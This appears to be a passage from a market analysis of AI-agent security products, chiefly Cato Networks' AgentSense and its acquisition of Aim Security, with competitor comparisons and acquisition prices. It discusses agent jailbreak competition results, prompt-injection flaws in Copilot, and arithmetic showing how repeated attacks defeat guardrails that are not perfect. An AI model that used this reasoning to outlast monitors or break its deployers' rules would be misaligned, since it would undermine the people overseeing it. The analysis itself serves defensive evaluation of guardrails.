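On 17 November 2026 Cato Networks (2026) announced AgentSense, a guardrail meant to stop harmful agent actions before they execute. By December Cato's website menu listed it separately from AI Security for Agents, which Cato also advertises as blocking risky actions "before they execute". Cato called AgentSense a "patented breakthrough". A patent is evidence that a method is new, but it doesn't show how many attacks the method stops.

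Six days after the announcement, TechRadar reported that Cato would pay $10,000 to anyone who could hack its tool for protecting AI agents (Cawley, 2026). The timing suggests that the tool was AgentSense.

An unclaimed $10,000 prize would be weak evidence that the tool works, because skilled attackers may have had better-paid work. To make the challenge informative, Cato would have to publish how many people tried, how often, and what counted as a successful hack. It would also have to show that the agent could still do its job with the tool in place, since a tool that blocked every action would also leave the prize unclaimed.

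### How often guardrails fail

Cato claims on its product pages "minimal false positives", a "consistently low false-positive rate" and "industry-leading precision, recall" (precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of violations caught). None of these pages gives a figure.

At least one competitor, Capsule Security, has given an accuracy figure. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Capsule Security launches AI shield to stop rogue acts* that Capsule's system for blocking agents' actions scored 98% on StepShield, which the company calls an independent academic benchmark, and reaches a decision in 71 milliseconds. Because accuracy combines two kinds of error, a buyer can't tell from the score whether the other 2% were attacks that got through or harmless actions that the system blocked, and these have very different consequences for a bank.

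*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* provides better evidence of how easily attackers can manipulate agents. It describes a public competition in which expert attackers spent a month trying to make agents running on 22 leading language models break their rules. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. The organisers then built a benchmark from the results, and its attacks succeeded almost every time against all the agents tested. The competition took place in 2025, so newer models may resist more of these attacks.

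The competition tested the agents themselves, and StepShield's 98% is a result for Capsule, so neither measures how well Aim's or Cato's guardrails work. The competition does show why repeated attacks are hard to guard against. If each attempt had a one in 30 chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker would have about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. With a guardrail that stopped 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked (an invented figure), that chance would fall to about 8% over 50 attempts but rise to about 81% over 1,000.

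Real attackers learn from their failures, so the bank's true odds are probably worse. Still, forcing an attacker to make twenty times as many attempts helps if someone reads the guard's log, because a thousand suspicious prompts from one account are hard to overlook.

False alarms also add up when an agent takes many steps. Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and the bank's agent needs 50 actions to finish a task. If the errors are independent, the guardrail will wrongly interrupt about 39% of tasks. The bank can reduce this by blocking only where a mistake would do serious harm. If it blocks suspicious emails and payments but only monitors searches, and a typical task includes two emails or payments, the guardrail will wrongly interrupt about 2% of tasks.

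## How Aim set itself apart from rival AI-security companies

Aim told companies that its platform covered every use of AI, replaced older data loss prevention software, took minutes to set up, let them permit AI instead of banning it, and drew on Aim's own research into vulnerabilities. Rivals made most of the same claims, but the research was the hardest part for them to copy.

### One platform for every use of AI

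Aim Security's *The AI Security Team* quotes Drew Robertson, a customer's security chief, as saying that Aim secured "the entire breadth of our GenAI use". Prompt Security, another Israeli start-up, offered nearly the same breadth. Its products, as *The Complete Platform for GenAI Security* (2024) describes them, covered employees, developers who use coding assistants, and homegrown applications. They were meant to find shadow AI, mask sensitive data in prompts, and block both prompt injection and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker floods an application with requests to run up its owner's AI bill.

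The one clear difference between the two companies' brochures was that Aim's offered scanning of models before release. Other rivals started from narrower products.

| Company | What it sold early on | Closest part of Aim's range |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Security | Protection for employees, developers and homegrown applications | Aim for End-Users and the AI Firewall |
| Lakera | Guardrails that developers add to their own applications | AI Firewall |
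| Protect AI | Security checks on AI models | AI-SPM |
| Palo Alto Networks | Discovery and control of employees' AI tools, added to its network security | Aim for End-Users |

Cato now claims breadth, with some justification. In SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks rolls out Neural Edge and AI Security* (2026), Marc Crudgington of Crane Worldwide Logistics says his company governs the AI its employees use, its homegrown applications and its agents with the policy engine that already protects its network. But administrators still write separate rules for chatbots, coding agents and guards, and Cato sells the employee and application services under separate licences.

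Competitors' comparison pages are a poor guide to what each product covers. Knostic's *Looking to compare Aim Security and Prompt Security?*, written in late 2025, found no documented controls for coding assistants at Aim and no clear emphasis on finding shadow AI, yet Aim had advertised visibility into "all AI applications, code assistants and copilots used by your workforce". Knostic also found no description of company-wide control of shadow AI in Prompt Security's documents, although Prompt Security had promised in its 2024 brochure to eliminate the risk. Knostic sells a competing product, which it concluded had the broadest coverage.

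### "Throw away your DLP"

Cato Networks did not follow Aim's boldest slogan after buying the company. In February 2026 it still recommended data loss prevention (DLP) for full handling of files, and its manuals treat DLP as a regular part of controlling AI use. Cato's *Recommended DLP Configuration to Monitor AI Apps* says that, for accounts created after 25 March 2025, its DLP by default records uploads to AI tools that contain personal data, financial data, access keys or legal documents.

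Besides matching patterns, this DLP service has machine-learning classifiers for contracts, patents and court documents, and customers can train one on their own files, according to Cato Networks' *Securing AI App Traffic*.

In *Stop Treating AI Like Another SaaS App*, Hakim Bobrov (2026), a product marketing manager at Cato, argues for using both pattern matching and checks that interpret a request's meaning. She points out that an employee can evade a pattern by removing the separators from a card number or splitting it across lines. She also gives the example of a prompt that mentions "the customer from yesterday's escalation". A public chatbot can't identify that customer, so the phrase alone reveals little. An assistant connected to the bank's files might look the customer up, so a check that interprets the request is more useful there.

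Each company's advice suited its product range. Aim had no conventional DLP product, while Cato sells DLP and AI security together. Cato's advice is still safer for a bank whose staff upload spreadsheets, given the limits on file inspection that Cato's own staff described.

Aim wasn't the only company to criticize DLP. Tenable's *Detecting AI Security Risks Requires Specialized Tools* urges companies to move beyond DLP, and Tenable had bought an AI-security start-up of its own. By contrast, Palo Alto Networks (2024) described its existing DLP service in August 2024 as the detection engine for its new AI product, and the company now says that language models "augment" traditional DLP.

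### Set-up in five minutes

Aim promised integration with a company's existing systems "in just 5 minutes". That is plausible for a read-only connection to ChatGPT Enterprise, or for an engineer pasting a few lines into a gateway's settings. Protecting every employee in a bank would take longer, because the bank has to roll out the plugin or route its traffic through Cato, and then write and test its rules. Cato's staff also advised customers to keep their older rules on AI tools during the change, and to set them to "monitor" before deleting them.

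Aona, a competitor, estimated in a September 2026 table that a new Cato customer would wait "days to weeks" for the first results. Aona offers no test to support this, and for its own product it lists only "Agree during scoping". A company already on Cato's network would presumably get results sooner, because it has done the slowest part of the work.

### Enabling AI instead of blocking it

In Aim Security's *Introducing Aim*, Getz wrote that he and Gruss found it "unbearable" to think that fear would hold generative AI back, and that they wanted security teams to become "true business enablers". This is a sales pitch, but there is also a practical argument for it. Hakim Bobrov says employees who can't use the tools they want find workarounds, and the security team then sees less than before. An employee with forty letters to answer, for example, could use an AI tool on her phone. Neither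 Getz nor Hakim Bobrov says how often this happens.

Aim's promise to help companies use generative AI securely did not set it apart from its rivals. Prompt Security invited companies to "embrace Generative AI with confidence", and Cloudflare called banning risky applications "the old playbook".

Whether the software enables AI use depends on the customer's rules, and a cautious bank could use Cato's platform to enforce the kind of ban that Aim's founders objected to. In one example in Cato's manual, a company finds an unknown AI tool for analysing code, sees that Cato's catalogue gives it a risk score of 6, and blocks it. In another, a research team may use ChatGPT while the firewall blocks every other use of generative AI tools.

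### Defences built on its own research

When Cato Networks bought Aim, it said the research team "underpins" the product and cited EchoLeak. This claim is better supported than the others because the team was still finding serious flaws in Copilot in 2026. Finding those flaws shows that the researchers understand how attackers think, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the product stops.

The commercial advantage is also temporary, because competitors can build detectors from a published attack. Cato reported the first of the 2026 Copilot flaws to Microsoft about four months before Simonovich published it, which gave Cato's engineers time to work on defences against a technique that rivals may not have known about.

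### What Cato paid, and who else was buying

Cato did not disclose the price, according to CyberScoop's *Cato Networks acquires AI security startup Aim Security*. Press reports put it at $350 million, and the research firm Forrester at $300–350 million. Globes' *Cato Networks buys Israeli GenAI co Aim Security* (2025) cites an estimate of $375 million from PitchBook, which tracks private deals. Globes also reports that Aim had 40 employees, so these estimates work out to $7.5–9.4 million per employee.

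Other security companies were paying similar sums. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight purchases in 18 months.

| Buyer | Company bought | Price | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Launch an AI security line in its Prisma range |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Check AI models in its security cloud |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Add control of AI use to its SASE platform |
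| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Add runtime guardrails for models and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detect and respond to threats involving AI |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Monitor generative AI use within its threat-detection product |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Protect models in use, within its application security range |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Extend its risk management to AI |

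The prices total roughly $2.5 billion, though several are estimates. All three start-ups in the earlier comparison are on the list. According to Forrester, the buyers wanted skilled people and a faster start, and above all didn't want to be the only large vendor with nothing to say about AI security. The start-ups also had reasons to sell, including customers' tight budgets and the cost of meeting each country's rules on where data and staff must be located.

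Acquisitions of AI-security companies continued through 2026. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, called bringing AI tools in-house a defining theme of much of the year. In August, Fortinet announced that it would buy Virtue AI, and in December, F5 agreed to pay about $700 million for Zenity, which secures AI agents.

### Why AI security suits a network company

If a bank's offices already connect through Cato, Cato carries their prompts to the chatbot and can check them on the way. A separate supplier would need its own proxy or software on the bank's computers, would be one more company holding customers' records, and would give the bank's staff another console to watch. Crudgington said that not having "another console or separate enforcement layer" was one of the biggest advantages for his company.

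Forrester expected such integrations to take time, though less than usual because the start-ups were small and had few products. Cato took about six months to integrate Aim's technology into its platform.

The same logic also favours Cato's larger competitors. Cloudflare and Palo Alto also put AI checks into networks they already run. Cisco has extended its guardrails from prompts to uploaded files as part of an existing package. Sacra's *Cato's Aim Advantage Eroded by AI* warns that if such features become standard within 12 to 18 months, customers will choose on price, existing contracts and ease of migration. Cisco could then offer AI controls to the more than 340,000 sites that use its networking. Sacra writes for investors and this is a forecast, but the products it describes are already on sale.

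### Why a company might still want a specialist

A network supplier can inspect only the traffic that reaches it. Aona makes this its main argument against Cato, saying that a device outside Cato's path is "outside its mechanism". Aona checks prompts on the device, and supports Firefox and Safari as well as the browsers that Cato's plugin covers.

That argument became somewhat weaker within weeks, when Cato launched a client that also inspects prompts on the device. Aona's claim that Cato documented no coaching inside the prompt was also wrong, or at least out of date, because Cato's staff had described "Are you sure?" notifications in February. Aona has a gap much like Cato's, since it admits that it doesn't cover personal and unmanaged devices. It also doesn't protect homegrown applications, and refers buyers who need that to Cato.

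A better reason to buy from a specialist is to avoid depending on one supplier. A bank that buys its network and its AI security from the same company finds it harder to replace either, and an outage may affect both. With a specialist's product, the bank can change networks and keep its AI security. Before Cato acquired it in September 2025, Aim could offer this independence to customers of any network company, including Cato's competitors. Cato has kept part of this advantage with its new client, which works alongside other suppliers' security tools.

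But an independent supplier may be acquired before a customer's contract ends. A bank that chose Aim, Lakera or Prompt Security in 2024 to avoid depending on a big platform was dealing with one by the end of 2025. It should have asked in advance what would happen to its product if the supplier were sold. Forrester suggests asking suppliers whether they will bundle an acquired product or sell it separately.

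### Which parts of Aim's range are likely to last

In October 2026 Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, predicted which kinds of AI security would survive as products. *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026) reports that he compared AI security with fraud detection, a market he had helped define at Gartner. Fraud vendors first sold separate tools for recognising devices and for applying rules. A real market formed once buyers needed to combine those signals and decide on each transaction as it happened. Care expects the lasting AI security product to be one that decides at runtime what an agent may do, taking into account whom it is acting for.

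Care's forecast is least favorable to Cato in AI security posture management (AI-SPM). Care expects model scanning and most posture management to become features of cloud-security platforms, data-security platforms or the tools developers use to build software. Cato's SASE network doesn't belong to any of these categories.

He also says that standalone detection of prompt injection is "on borrowed time", because gateways and AI providers will build it into their own products. This threatens a large part of what Aim sold as its AI Firewall. Cato's guards already work inside other companies' gateways, but a gateway's owner could replace them with its own. Providers' filters are not yet good enough to replace outside checks, as the latest Copilot flaws showed. A provider also doesn't know which customer details a particular bank wants masked, so the firewall's masking looks less likely to be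 replaced than its injection detector.

Several network platforms already monitor employees' prompts. This would be a problem for Aim if it were independent, but it matters less to Aim's owner, Cato, which has such a platform. Still, a separate fee per user will be harder to justify if Cisco includes similar checks in a package.

Control of agents has the best prospects, and AgentSense is the Cato product that best matches Care's description. Competitors have also concluded that agent control is the most promising area. F5 bought CalypsoAI's defences in 2025, but Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, reports that F5 wanted Zenity for uses its existing technology didn't cover. F5 agreed to pay almost four times as much for Zenity as it had for CalypsoAI. Zenity's software checks each action an agent takes and can block the action or shut the agent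 down.

Kerravala (2026), in *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*, explains that testing an agent before release isn't enough, because its behaviour can change whenever somebody updates its model, connects a new tool or gives it a wider job. He still wants companies to test agents before release and again after each such change, so some of the work Aim put under AI-SPM remains necessary even if nobody buys it as a separate product.

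Care's condition about whom the agent is acting for is the difficult part. When the bank's complaints agent looks up an account, the lookup is proper if the account belongs to the customer who wrote the letter and a breach if it belongs to her neighbour, but the two requests look almost identical. Cato's new client links each action by an agent on an employee's computer to a user and a device. But the bank's customers aren't users of its network, so the bank's engineers would have to tell the guard which customer the agent is serving.
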